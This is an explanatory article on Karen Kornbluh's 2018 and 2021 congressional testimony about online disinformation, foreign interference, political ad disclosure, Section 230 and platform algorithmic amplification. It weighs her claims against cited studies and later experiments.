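# Karen Kornbluh's testimony to Congress on disinformation, foreign interference and platform regulation

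## Who is Karen Kornbluh, and what was Congress considering when she spoke?

Karen Kornbluh is an American technology policy specialist and former diplomat who spoke on the record in Congress in 2018 and 2021 about disinformation, false or misleading material spread on purpose. She focused on platforms, the large online services such as Facebook and YouTube that carry and rank users' posts. She argued that the United States still governed them with rules from the mid-1990s and asked lawmakers to update those rules.

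In the Clinton administration, Kornbluh held senior posts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and was deputy chief of staff at the Treasury. The Aspen Institute's *Karen Kornbluh* credits her with coordinating work on key parts of the early internet policy framework. From 2009 to 2012 she was US ambassador to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, where she led work on what Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh* calls the first global internet policymaking principles. When she spoke to Congress, she was directing technology policy work at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic cooperation. She later ran the White House's National Artificial Intelligence Office, until January 2025. She is now an adjunct professor at Columbia University, according to Columbia SIPA's *Karen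 Kornbluh*. The Milken Institute's *Karen Kornbluh* lists her as its senior adviser on emerging technology and as a visiting fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

### The three appearances

| Date | Body | Subject | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2018 | Helsinki Commission (staff briefing) | Computational propaganda and online disinformation | Transparency, above all about who pays for online political advertising |
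| 28 October 2021 | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Platforms and the amplification of domestic extremism | Outside access to platform data, and an enforceable code of conduct for the industry |
| 1 December 2021 | House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology | Changes to platforms' legal immunity | A clarified Section 230, with updated powers for regulators |

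The 2018 event was a briefing by the Helsinki Commission, formally the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which is a US government agency rather than a congressional committee. It monitors human rights and security commitments among 57 countries. Members of Congress hold most of its seats, but Mark Toner, a State Department adviser on its staff, presided that morning, and the list of participants includes no senator or representative. The government printer nevertheless files the transcript, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Lies, Bots, and Social Media* (2019), as a "Joint House and Senate Hearing". The 2021 Senate event was a formal hearing, and its chairman, Gary Peters, swore in the witnesses.

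She may have testified on other occasions. A second Milken Institute profile, *Karen Kornbluh*, describes her as a witness before Congress and the European Parliament. Her colleague Laura Rosenberger was the German Marshall Fund's witness at the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 1 August 2018, though readers might attribute that testimony to Kornbluh.

The commission met in November 2018 to discuss computational propaganda, with no bill before it. Kornbluh's fellow panellist Matt Chessen, a State Department technology adviser, defined computational propaganda as the use of information technology to manipulate what people perceive and how they behave. The pressing worry was foreign interference, a covert attempt by a foreign state or its agents to influence another country's politics. The midterm elections had taken place three weeks earlier, and the third panellist, Nina Jankowicz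 of the Wilson Center, said that more than a hundred Facebook and Instagram accounts probably run by Russia's Internet Research Agency were still active the day before the vote. Facebook removed them after a tip from the FBI. The speakers were most interested in the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill to extend broadcast-style disclosure rules to online political advertising, which had not passed. They also expected a debate on a federal privacy law, since California had just adopted its own.

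By October 2021 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs was looking at home-grown violence. Peters opened the hearing with the murder of 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue, the shooting in El Paso and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and asked what part the platforms had played in spreading extreme material before each attack. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had recently disclosed the internal documents known as the Facebook Papers. The committee's senior Republican, Rob Portman, said he was drafting a bill with Senator Chris Coons to make the largest platforms share data with researchers (*Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism*, 2022). He also asked whether it was time to revisit Section 230.

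The House subcommittee took up that question five weeks later, with several bills already under consideration. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2021) called the hearing the first of two on legislation to hold social media companies accountable. The second, a week later, would cover consumer protection bills. Frank Pallone chaired the full Committee on Energy and Commerce, whose members had warned for several years that they would legislate if the platforms did not regulate themselves.

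### Section 230 and its two protections

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. It grew out of a dispute that committee staff described in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on “Holding Big Tech Accountable”* (2021). The investment firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, an early online service, for defamation after a user of a Prodigy bulletin board accused the firm of crimes. Prodigy made a practice of deleting notes it found offensive or in "bad taste", and in 1995 a New York court held that the company had opened itself to a publisher's liability by choosing to exercise this editorial control. On that reasoning, a service that moderated its boards took on more legal risk than one that removed nothing.

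Congress responded with two protections. Subsection (c)(1) provides that no one may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Under this rule, Stratton Oakmont's claim against Prodigy would fail, though the firm could still sue the user who made the accusation. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. If Prodigy had deleted a crude but lawful note and its author had sued for damages, Prodigy could have relied on (c)(2).

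In practice, most of the protection comes from (c)(1). Courts have read it to cover a service's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and often its decisions about how to structure a site. It does not require good faith. Neither subsection covers content that the platform itself creates, and the immunity does not extend to federal criminal law, intellectual property law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act or certain laws on prostitution and sex trafficking. Congress added the last of these exceptions in 2018, the only time it had narrowed the immunity.

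A platform usually raises Section 230 at the start of a lawsuit, before the other side has any right to see internal documents. Staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce noted that early dismissal spares both sides the expensive stages of litigation. It also means that the courts seldom reveal how a platform works, which is relevant to Kornbluh's complaint that the public learns about platforms mainly from whistleblowers.

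Her account of the law became more exact over time. In 2018 she described Section 230 as a kind of bargain in which platforms took down harmful material and in return were not treated as publishers. The text contains no such condition, and (c)(1) protects a service that removes nothing, though her description may be a fair summary of what Congress hoped for. In her statement to the House, *Karen Kornbluh Written Testimony*, Kornbluh (2021) distinguished the two provisions, calling (c)(2) essential because it encourages services to screen out illegal and dangerous content. She objected to broad readings of (c)(1), which she said had immunised platforms whose supposedly neutral tools magnify unlawful material.

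### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Kornbluh wanted a regulator as well as lawsuits, and she usually meant the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A typical target is a company that breaks its promises to users. The agency can sue such a company in court or bring a case before its own administrative judges. Many cases end in a consent decree, a binding settlement that sets conditions on the company's conduct. The FTC can also write general consumer protection rules, but through a slower procedure than most federal agencies use.

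At the 2018 briefing, Kornbluh said the FTC had sought wider rulemaking authority but did not get it because lawmakers took the provision out of a bill. She said the agency had anticipated many of the problems in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, in its consent decree with Facebook, but could not afford the computer scientists it needed to follow up. She added that the agency "doesn't have subpoena power".

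That last statement was wrong. Section 9 of the Federal Trade Commission Act authorises the agency to subpoena witnesses and documents, and in consumer protection cases it can also use civil investigative demands to compel companies to hand over material. The agency routinely uses these powers in its investigations. The mistake doesn't refute her wider complaint, because the agency still needs people who can interpret the records it obtains, and a demand made during an investigation doesn't give outsiders a continuing view of what a platform is doing.

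Her later requests leaned on the powers that the FTC does have. In the Senate she proposed that platforms commit to a code of conduct and that the FTC punish breaches under Section 5. (One line of the printed transcript has "FCC" in this passage. The next mention of enforcement, and her written statement, have FTC.)

### Her history of internet policy

Kornbluh based all three appearances on the same historical argument. She set it out most fully in 2018, drawing on an article she had written for *Foreign Affairs* after people asked how a longtime supporter of the internet could want more regulation.

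Kornbluh said that government had shaped the internet from the beginning, though many people think it was "immaculately conceived in garages and dorm rooms" without any policy. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made the established telephone networks connect with competitors. Regulators let AOL, then a leading internet provider, use those networks without paying what long-distance carriers paid; otherwise, she said, there would have been a permanent charge for sending an email. Section 230 limited the legal risk of letting anybody speak. Privacy policy relied on notice and consent, and engineers and civil society groups settled many technical rules among themselves. The Clinton administration called much of this deregulation, but Kornbluh saw it as a policy in favour of competition and openness that suited a network of small sites, where a dissident or a blogger could reach readers directly.

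Then, in her telling, the network changed but policy did not. A few companies came between speakers and readers. They use software to choose which posts each person sees, aiming to keep people online so they can be shown more advertisements. In December 2021 she told the House that Facebook and Google took about half of advertising dollars, and that Facebook had more members than most major religions. Users often could not tell why they were seeing something or who had paid for it.

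Attempts to catch up had failed. Congress did not adopt the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign spending, deadlocked. Competition authorities judged mergers mainly by their effect on consumer prices, a poor measure when a service is free, and the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. The OECD principles she had negotiated, which supported free expression and the free flow of information while leaving room for national policy, also had little follow-up.

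Kornbluh was bothered most that Americans had never debated what social media was for and what duties should come with it. They had that debate when broadcasting arrived, and stations then had to serve the public interest, air local news, identify advertisements and offer rival candidates the same prices for airtime. Public television followed, and cable brought C-SPAN, which televises Congress. "If our campaigns are all taking place online," she said, "maybe we have to update our campaign finance laws." She thought consumer protection laws might need updating too.

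The weakest part of this argument is the comparison with broadcasting. Kornbluh explained that the country could take a different approach to free speech on television because broadcasters used the public airwaves. Platforms do not depend on a broadcast licence, so the comparison is a much stronger argument for holding a public debate than for imposing the same duties. Chessen, who was also on the panel, questioned her claim about centralisation. He recalled that MySpace and Friendster had dominated social media until Facebook out-innovated them, and he was not convinced that Facebook was safe from the same fate. He conceded that a user's network of contacts would be very hard to rebuild elsewhere, which is much of the reason Facebook has been harder to displace.

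### Kyle Parker's objection

The sharpest challenge at the briefing came from Kyle Parker, an audience member who worked for the Helsinki Commission. He said that many of the proposed solutions sounded to him like "so much manipulation to correct other manipulation". He wondered whether the panel was simply recoiling from what a more democratic public square looks like, particularly to a generation that had grown up with one trusted newsreader at seven o'clock. He did not trust *The New York Times*, and he called "Orwellian" a bill that, as he remembered it, would have given the Department of Homeland Security a hundred million dollars to educate Americans about consuming news. He thought that bans only drive traffic to copies of the banned material, and that people should instead read sceptically, get off the internet and talk to their neighbours.

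Kornbluh answered that government's role is transparency, because education cannot help people who lack the facts they need to be sceptical. A reader may not know that an account is a bot, or that a post has far fewer enthusiastic supporters than it appears to have. She gave the example of Blacktivist, a page that seemed to belong to like-minded activists but was run by Russians. She did not consider a place where so much was hidden to be a real public square. Under her approach, government would not decide what was true or which outlets deserved approval. She pointed out that even Justice Antonin Scalia had seen a place for transparency in political speech.

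This is a good answer on disclosure, because Parker wanted citizens to judge for themselves and knowing who is speaking helps them do so. But Kornbluh had also suggested that morning that platforms "whitelist" news outlets that follow accepted journalistic procedures, so that readers could recognise them. She left that choice to the companies and wanted them to consider an outlet's practices instead of its opinions. Whitelisting would still steer readers towards some publishers, which is close to what Parker distrusted. His objection has more force against her 2021 Senate proposals, in which she asked platforms to slow the spread of some material while reviewers examined it.

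## What did she propose against foreign interference and hidden political funding?

Kornbluh's 2018 remarks centered on an American advertising campaign whose funders nobody could trace and on Blacktivist, a Russian-run page. She mostly proposed forms of disclosure, which suit the first case much better than the second.

### Secure America Now and Blacktivist

Young Mie Kim, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, had asked volunteers to record the political advertisements they saw online during the 2016 campaign. One set imitated travel promotions and showed Paris under Sharia law, with the Mona Lisa covered and an Arabic sign on the Eiffel Tower. A small credit identified Secure America Now as the sponsor, but Kornbluh said Kim could trace the ads no further. The donors became known only because the watchdog group OpenSecrets contacted the sponsor's accountant, who mistakenly sent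 a tax filing without blacking out their names.

Kornbluh told the briefing that the money came from the Mercers, but only some of it did. The hedge-fund billionaire Robert Mercer gave $2 million and was the largest of three donors, according to Buncombe (2018), in *Billionaire Trump backer Robert Mercer funded group that produced anti-Muslim ads*. Another funder was 45Committee, which Talking Points Memo's *Mercer, Other GOP Mega-Donors Paid For ‘Islamic States Of America’ Ads* describes as itself a dark money group, meaning one that spends on politics without having to disclose its donors. So even the unredacted filing didn't show where some of the money originally came from.

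Fortune's *Facebook, Google helped conservative group during 2016 election* (2017) reports that Facebook and Google competed for the group's business and helped its agency, Harris Media, target the advertisements. Voters in swing states such as Nevada and North Carolina saw them. A company that advises a client on reaching voters could presumably also ask where the client's money comes from.

Users who joined Blacktivist, by contrast, first saw posts that felt familiar and then gradually met more radical ones. Kornbluh called this "affinity fraud", a term usually applied to swindlers who pose as members of their victims' own church or ethnic group. She also mentioned a Russian account that impersonated the Tennessee Republican Party. Such groups create a false consensus, because members think many people share a view when a few operators may be producing most of the posts. Her fellow panellist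 Matt Chessen explained that people tend to trust those who resemble them and find an idea more persuasive when many others seem to endorse it. Neither speaker estimated how many people Blacktivist had radicalised.

### Ten sites and 65 percent of the links

Kornbluh cited a Knight Foundation finding to show that a few sources can look like many. She said that just 10 sites were responsible for 65 percent of the links to fake news and conspiracy sites on Twitter during the 2016 election. Knight Foundation's *Seven ways misinformation spread during the 2016 election* gives the same figure, which comes from a study the foundation commissioned, *Disinformation, ‘Fake News’ and Influence Campaigns on Twitter* (Hindman and Barash, 2018). The study covered more than 10 million tweets linking to over 600 such sites.

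She quoted the number correctly but overstated its scope when she spoke of fake news "all over the internet", since the study covered only Twitter. The 65 percent is also a share only of links to disreputable sites, which together drew about 13 percent as many links as a comparison set of national news outlets. The study is even weaker evidence of foreign interference. Of more than 2,700 publicly identified accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, only 65 appeared in its maps, and Hindman and Barash thought that hundreds of other accounts probably did more to spread fake news.

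Their results do support her preference for looking at outlets instead of individual articles. Nine of the ten leading sites were still in or near the top ten about six months later, so a reviewer would not need a new list every week. But the study's one success involved much harsher treatment than Kornbluh proposed. A site called The Real Strategy lost its Twitter account, its place on forums such as Reddit and part of the bot network supporting it. Tweets linking to it fell from more than 700,000 in the election sample to 1,534 in the later one.

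### Her remedies

Kornbluh's first proposal was the *Honest Ads Act*. The U.S. Senate's 2023 version of the bill would apply to platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors in the United States. Each political ad would carry a visible notice naming its sponsor, and the notice would have to stay attached when a viewer shared the ad on the same platform. Platforms would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep foreign nationals from buying election ads, directly or indirectly.

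The same bill would require a public archive of political advertisements from any buyer who spends more than $500 a year on a platform. For each advertisement, the archive would include a copy, a description of the audience that received it, the number of views, the dates and the approximate cost. It would also list the buyer's name, a contact person and the buyer's chief executives or board members. Platforms had already built voluntary archives by 2018, but Kornbluh said the researcher Jonathan Albright had found all kinds of problems in them. In her 2021 Senate statement, she asked for archives that outsiders could search and sort using an API, which lets other software query the records directly.

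An archive can document advertisements thoroughly but include little about their funding. The liberal group News for Democracy appeared in Facebook's archive in October 2018. FACT's *Complaint re News for Democracy*, filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), cites the group's archive entries and an article in *The Atlantic* that called it "secretive".

Kornbluh proposed a know-your-customer rule, which would require platforms to find out who is really paying for a political advertisement. The idea comes from banks, which must establish who their customers are before handling their money. Under her version, Secure America Now could not buy advertising until the platform had learned who funded the group.

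Kornbluh never settled how far the rule should go. In October 2021 she told the Senate that it should "prevent" dark money or foreign actors from funding advertisements, but in her December statement to the House she wanted dark money groups "unmasked". Federal law already bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections, so a check by the platform would help enforce an existing ban. But blocking ads from domestic groups that lawfully withhold their donors' names would be a new restriction on speech. She also did not say how large a donation would have to be for the rule to apply, or how a platform should verify the answers.

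The Honest Ads Act would require much less than this. Its findings call for disclosure of "the true and original source of money", but its operative text defines a sponsor as the person purchasing the advertisement. A platform that names the wrong sponsor would be protected from liability if it relied in good faith on what the buyer told it. The bill would extend some existing FEC reporting duties to online advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election. Those reports can reveal donors, though the FEC has generally required nonprofits to name only people who gave to fund such advertising.

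Her whitelist would mark news outlets that follow accepted journalistic procedures. She wanted it to restore information that readers lose on social media feeds, where, she said, everything appears in the same font. A printed newspaper separates news from opinion, names its editors and puts bylines on articles, all of which readers can use to judge it.

She also wondered whether platforms should treat political advertising differently from commercial advertising. She mentioned a proposal by Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's information commissioner, to pause political microtargeting, but doubted that the First Amendment would allow it.

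### One advertisement, from donor to viewer

Mercer and others gave money to Secure America Now, which hired Harris Media to produce videos and work with Facebook and Google to place them. A voter in Nevada saw one of these videos, a mock travel advertisement showing Paris under Sharia law. The table compares what that voter would have learned under each rule with what a follower of Blacktivist would have learned when reading an ordinary post.

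| Rule | Secure America Now's paid advertisement | Blacktivist's unpaid post |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor notice | The group's name, which the advertisement already gave | Nothing |
| Public archive | The audience, cost and dates, and the names of the group's leaders | Nothing |
| Know-your-customer rule | Mercer and 45Committee, but the donors behind 45Committee only if the duty reaches a second layer | Nothing, unless the page also buys advertising |
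| Marking of news outlets | Nothing, since the group is not a news outlet | At most, the absence of a mark |

For this advertisement, only the know-your-customer rule would have answered Kornbluh's question. The group aimed the videos at receptive voters, so most Americans never saw them. The archive would still have helped by giving journalists and opponents a public copy they could reply to during the campaign.

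Jankowicz, also on the panel, supported the Honest Ads Act but warned that advertising was only a fraction of the malicious material on social media. She said performance figures for the Internet Research Agency's advertisements, released by House Democrats, showed that plenty of its material did very well without payment. Some of its pages had gained audiences of hundreds of thousands of people who trusted them. She added that similar content was moving into closed Facebook groups, which outsiders could not search.

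Advertising rules might still hinder such a campaign at the start. According to the 2023 bill's findings, foreign operators use paid advertisements to test messages and to recruit audiences for later unpaid posts. Once the audience exists, though, a platform has to find the false account. Chessen thought the best tools for this detected coordinated behaviour without assessing content. None of the remedies Kornbluh set out that morning would let readers know whether they were dealing with a bot or with Russians.

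Chessen also questioned whether disclosure changes minds at all. He said that supermarket food carries plenty of nutritional information, yet the country still has an obesity epidemic. He suspected that people who shared the Sharia images were expressing an identity more than a belief about Paris. If he is right, naming Mercer would have helped reporters and regulators more than viewers.

### The First Amendment and the problem of neutral judges

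A rule that names the buyer of a political advertisement stands on fairly firm ground. The Supreme Court upheld the disclosure requirements of the McCain-Feingold campaign finance law in 2003, and did so again by 8–1 in 2010. (The transcript from the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe has Kornbluh saying that the Court had not "validated" the provision she had in mind. She may have said "invalidated", which would fit her argument better.)

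Requiring the buyer to name its donors is riskier. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, decided in July 2021, the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state's attorney general. It held that such a rule must be narrowly tailored to the government's purpose, because exposure can deter people from joining or supporting a cause. Kornbluh did not discuss the case in her written statements later that year. Donors may also have had no say in a particular advertisement. Georgetown University's *Factsheet* (2019) lists the businessman Ronald Lauder among Secure America Now's funders, and he later disavowed the videos. Congress could limit the rule to large gifts made specifically for political advertising. That would be easier to defend in court, but donors could avoid being named by giving for general purposes.

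Disclosure duties can also lead platforms to drop political advertising. Maryland passed a law in 2018 that made websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried, and Google responded by refusing such advertisements in the state. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked the law as applied to a group of newspapers. It reasoned that a site with little to gain from political advertising will drop it to avoid the burden. The Honest Ads Act exempts newspapers' own sites from its archive duty, which removes the most sympathetic challengers, but other platforms would still have an incentive to drop political advertising.

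Marking outlets is less of a constitutional problem if platforms do it voluntarily, but it is hard to do neutrally, as Kornbluh's own examples show. She named *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* as traditional press, and Breitbart and the Daily Caller as outlets that work differently. She said the Daily Caller was different because of its funding by the Koch brothers, but also because of the conspiracy theories it had carried, which is a judgement about content. Chessen could accept a list based on objective criteria, but thought it would become far more problematic once platforms judged what an outlet published. A conspiracy site can also print bylines and a masthead. Kornbluh's proposal would usefully tell readers how an outlet says it works, but platforms would still face the accusations of political bias that she hoped to end.

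### What became of the proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed the Honest Ads Act. Lindsey Graham became its main Republican sponsor in 2019, after John McCain's death, and Attorney General William Barr agreed to review the bill, according to Roll Call's *Graham, Klobuchar introduce internet ads bill to boost transparency* (2019). The House approved its main provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a much larger election bill that the Senate did not pass. Amy Klobuchar, Graham and Mark Warner reintroduced the Honest Ads Act in February 2023, and it went to the Senate Rules Committee. Derek Kilmer and Mike Gallagher then reintroduced it in the House, according to the Center for American Progress' *Honest Ads Act Would Help Curb Foreign Influence in Elections*. Both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the sponsors do not appear to have revived the bill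 since.

The FEC acted on a smaller part of the problem. A rule it adopted in December 2022 requires a "paid for by" statement on political advertisements placed for a fee on websites, apps and other digital services. The rule covers all such advertisements by political committees. For other groups, it covers only those that expressly support or oppose a candidate or ask for contributions, so a mock travel video that never mentions voting could fall outside it. The rule does not create an archive of advertisements or require groups to disclose their donors. When the Honest Ads Act's sponsors introduced their bill two months later, they said the commission's regulations still gave voters too little information. The FEC lost its quorum in spring 2025, and without one it cannot write rules or decide enforcement cases.

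Kornbluh's know-your-customer idea has come closest to a federal bill in the area of commercial advertising fraud, which she barely discussed. Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced the SCAM Act in February 2026. It would make platforms verify an advertiser's legal name, location and identity documents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act (SCAM Act) was introduced to Senate* (2026) explains. Those checks would establish that an advertiser exists, but not who finances it. Another bipartisan bill, which KSL's *Congress pushes to require social media influencers to disclose some payments* (2026) covered in August, would make influencers disclose payments from foreign governments for political messages. Advertising archives miss these payments because the money goes to the speaker and not to the platform.

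### The European Union's regulation

The EU has gone much further with *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which covers political advertising online and offline and has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2021, between Kornbluh's two appearances that year, but it had announced the plan in 2020, so the resemblance to her requests is not evidence that she influenced it.

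Every political advertisement must carry a label and say who paid for it and how much it cost. The regulation also requires disclosure of any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor, for example through ownership or power over its decisions. This comes close to a know-your-customer rule, but it might not cover a donor who gave $2 million to a group like Secure America Now and left the decisions to its president. The law also provides for a public repository of online political advertisements and bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* set out both measures when negotiators reached their deal.

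In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising firms may serve only sponsors who are EU citizens, permanent residents with a right to vote in it, or organisations based in the EU that no foreign entity controls. National governments may set a longer period. Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force* notes that in practice sponsors declare their own eligibility. A foreign agent can therefore lie, much as it could to an American platform that relies on advertisers' good faith.

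In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta, Facebook's owner, made the same decision in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty and practical difficulty. They had some reason to, since the Commission published its guidelines only two days before the rules applied in full, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reported. Their withdrawal closed a channel for covert foreign advertising, but lawful parties and campaign groups had also used it to reach voters. Campaigners on Facebook now have to rely on unpaid posts. The regulation places duties on businesses that provide political advertising services, normally for payment, so an unpaid post from a page like Blacktivist would still carry no sponsor notice.

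## What did she say platform design does, and how did she want it checked?

In her written testimony to the Senate in October 2021, Kornbluh was mainly concerned with unpaid posts, which advertising rules do little about. She argued that the design of large platforms pulls some users towards violent extremism (Kornbluh, 2021, *Written Testimony*). She accepted that these users are a small share of the total, but at Facebook's size that is still a great many people. She thought removing posts afterwards came too late.

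### From a first click to a militia group

Kornbluh's argument begins with algorithmic amplification, the extra reach that material gets because a platform's software ranks or recommends it. Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor who testified alongside her, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the process is neutral at first. The software scores each person's tastes and offers whatever seems likely to keep them online. O'Neil likes crafts, so she expected it to show her more and more yarn until she became "an extremist with respect to yarn". Kornbluh worried about people who started with a militia page, because Facebook then pointed them to other militias.

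Facebook let organisers create invitation links and suggested people to invite, so they could recruit from existing conspiracy and militia groups. Some page operators attracted followers with pictures of cute animals, then sold the page to a buyer who filled it with extremist posts. When Facebook punished a group, its organisers could easily start again under a new name.

Provocative advertisements also cost less per response. Facebook's auction considers both the advertiser's bid and how likely people are to respond. Suppose 1 in 100 viewers responds to a party's ten-point plan and 4 in 100 respond to an angry attack. If each showing costs two cents, the party must bid $2 per response for the plan but only 50 cents for the attack. Kornbluh said parties had complained to Facebook that only incendiary material got distributed.

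Kornbluh thought moderators could not keep up, and compared them to Lucy and Ethel at the candy conveyor belt in *I Love Lucy*. Facebook had also exempted many prominent users from its ordinary rules.

### The evidence from inside Facebook

Most of Kornbluh's figures came from the Facebook Papers or earlier leaks, usually through newspaper reports. They are good evidence that Facebook's staff knew of a problem, but weaker evidence of how many people the platform radicalised.

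In 2019 Facebook researchers opened an account for "Carol Smith", an invented 41-year-old conservative mother in North Carolina. In less than a week Facebook recommended material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement that accuses prominent people of trafficking children. Within three weeks, Kornbluh said, Facebook showed Carol an account associated with the Three Percenters, a militia. The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) reproduced parts of the study in a majority staff report. The researchers had given Carol only general interests in conservative news and humour, and by the third week her feed was "a constant flow of misleading, polarizing, and low quality content".

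The test used a single account for an invented person. It recorded what Facebook offered that account, but could not measure how many real users would have accepted the offers or been radicalised by them. Tom Alison, the head of the Facebook app, told committee staff that the company had since tightened its recommendation policies and banned QAnon content.

Kornbluh also said that Facebook's recommendations were responsible for 64 percent of new members of extremist groups in 2016. She placed this figure among findings about American groups, but according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, it came from research on groups focused on German politics. The figure does not show how many of those people would have found such a group anyway. She also said that 70 percent of Facebook's American political groups were full of hate, misinformation and other violations. *The Wall Street Journal*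 had reported a similar finding that January, but only for the 100 most active civic groups, which may well have been worse than the rest.

She reported that 0.3 percent of members in groups for Stop the Steal, the movement that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, sent 30 percent of the invitations. Per person, they sent on average about 140 times as many as the other members. Such heavy use by a few determined organisers is a strong argument for capping bulk invitations, which she did not specifically request, and a weaker one against ranking software.

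On moderation, she reported that Facebook acted on only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. In a July 2019 company memo, the estimate was about 2 percent. Meta told the committee that, of the hate speech it removed, it found more than 95 percent before anyone reported it. Both claims can be true. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, 38 of which it found itself, it has found 95 percent of what it removed but left up 96 percent of the total.

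Facebook preferred a third measure, the share of content views that were of hate speech. In October 2021 it said this share was about 0.05 percent, roughly half the level of nine months earlier. This measure is a better guide to what an ordinary user sees. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who also testified, thought it was a mistake to focus on the ordinary user, because a sizeable minority sees and produces an enormous amount of the worst material.

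Two other findings support Kornbluh's case about amplification better than the numbers she stressed. Facebook's ranking software used a model that favoured posts likely to set off further interactions, and the company's researchers expected that removing it for civic posts would reduce civic misinformation by 30 to 50 percent. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing such changes, but according to an April 2020 memo, the company would not launch any that materially reduced its measure of interaction.

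Kornbluh also told senators that East European troll farms had targeted 140 million Americans. *MIT Technology Review*, which had obtained the internal report, said the farms reached that many each month, and that three-quarters of those users had never followed any of the pages. Facebook's software had therefore shown the material to people who had not asked for it. But much of it seems to have been clickbait made for money rather than calls to violence.

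The last step, from recommendations to killing, has the least support. Kornbluh cited Steven Carrillo, an Air Force sergeant who killed a security officer and a sheriff's deputy in 2020. He had engaged on Facebook with the Boogaloo movement, an armed anti-government network, and bought a rifle-conversion device from a website that advertised to its groups. She did not show that a recommendation had led him there. Persily also relayed the companies' defence that hateful material is common on encrypted services such as WhatsApp, which do not rank posts.

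### What later experiments found

Academics working with Meta ran several large experiments during the 2020 election and published the results in 2023. Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In a second experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. These people saw less untrustworthy news but also learned less about current events. Nyhan and colleagues cut the material people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, without a measurable effect on polarisation.

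These results are evidence against the claim that feed ranking makes the average user more extreme in a short time. They are much weaker evidence against Kornbluh's narrower claim, because a study of average attitudes could easily miss a few people moving towards violence. Critics also pointed out in 2024 that Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation for part of the study, so the ordinary feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

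A study of YouTube by Chen and colleagues, also from 2023, is harder for her to answer. It found that the audience for extremist channels was mostly people who already held strong racial or gender resentments. Many subscribed to the channels or reached them through links from elsewhere, and other users rarely saw the channels recommended.

More recent experiments suggest that ranking plays a larger role. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 campaign. When they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down, participants warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 X users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on moved some political opinions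 in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. People shown the ranked feed had followed new accounts and kept following them afterwards. A test that only switches ranking off, as Meta's did, could miss this kind of effect. Neither experiment tested whether ranking leads anyone to violence.

### Flight recorder transparency

Kornbluh's first remedy was flight recorder transparency, meaning that outsiders would have continuing access to platform data, much as investigators get a plane's flight data after a crash. "We shouldn't need a whistleblower to access data," she wrote. She wanted the FTC to require routine public audits of how platforms enforce their own rules. She also wanted researchers to have access to past data, with protections for users' privacy.

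Crash investigators know what went wrong and which aircraft to examine, but a platform has billions of users and may be harming some of them in ways nobody has thought to check. O'Neil told senators that she would not audit Facebook's whole algorithm because there were too many people it might hurt. Four years earlier, she said, it would not have occurred to her to check for dangers to the Rohingya in Myanmar. She proposed testing for a particular harm to a particular group instead. Kornbluh's audits would be more useful if they did this. For example, an auditor could repeat the Carol Smith test with thousands of accounts and publish how often Facebook recommends a militia.

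Under Persily's detailed plan, the FTC and the National Science Foundation would vet researchers, and platforms would have no say over who was admitted. He did not want the data to go to a government agency, because of the risk of surveillance. To illustrate the difficulty researchers faced, he cited a New York University team that Facebook had removed from its platform for collecting data on targeted advertising.

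Transparency also drew more agreement from Republicans than any other remedy. Rob Portman objected that Kornbluh had concentrated on right-wing extremism when the problem ran across the political spectrum. She agreed that the algorithms were not partisan. Portman then argued that Congress needed better data before it could regulate. Ron Johnson doubted that anyone could judge truth without bias. He complained that Facebook had shut down a support group for people who said vaccines had injured them, just as it grew from 2,000 members to 5,000.

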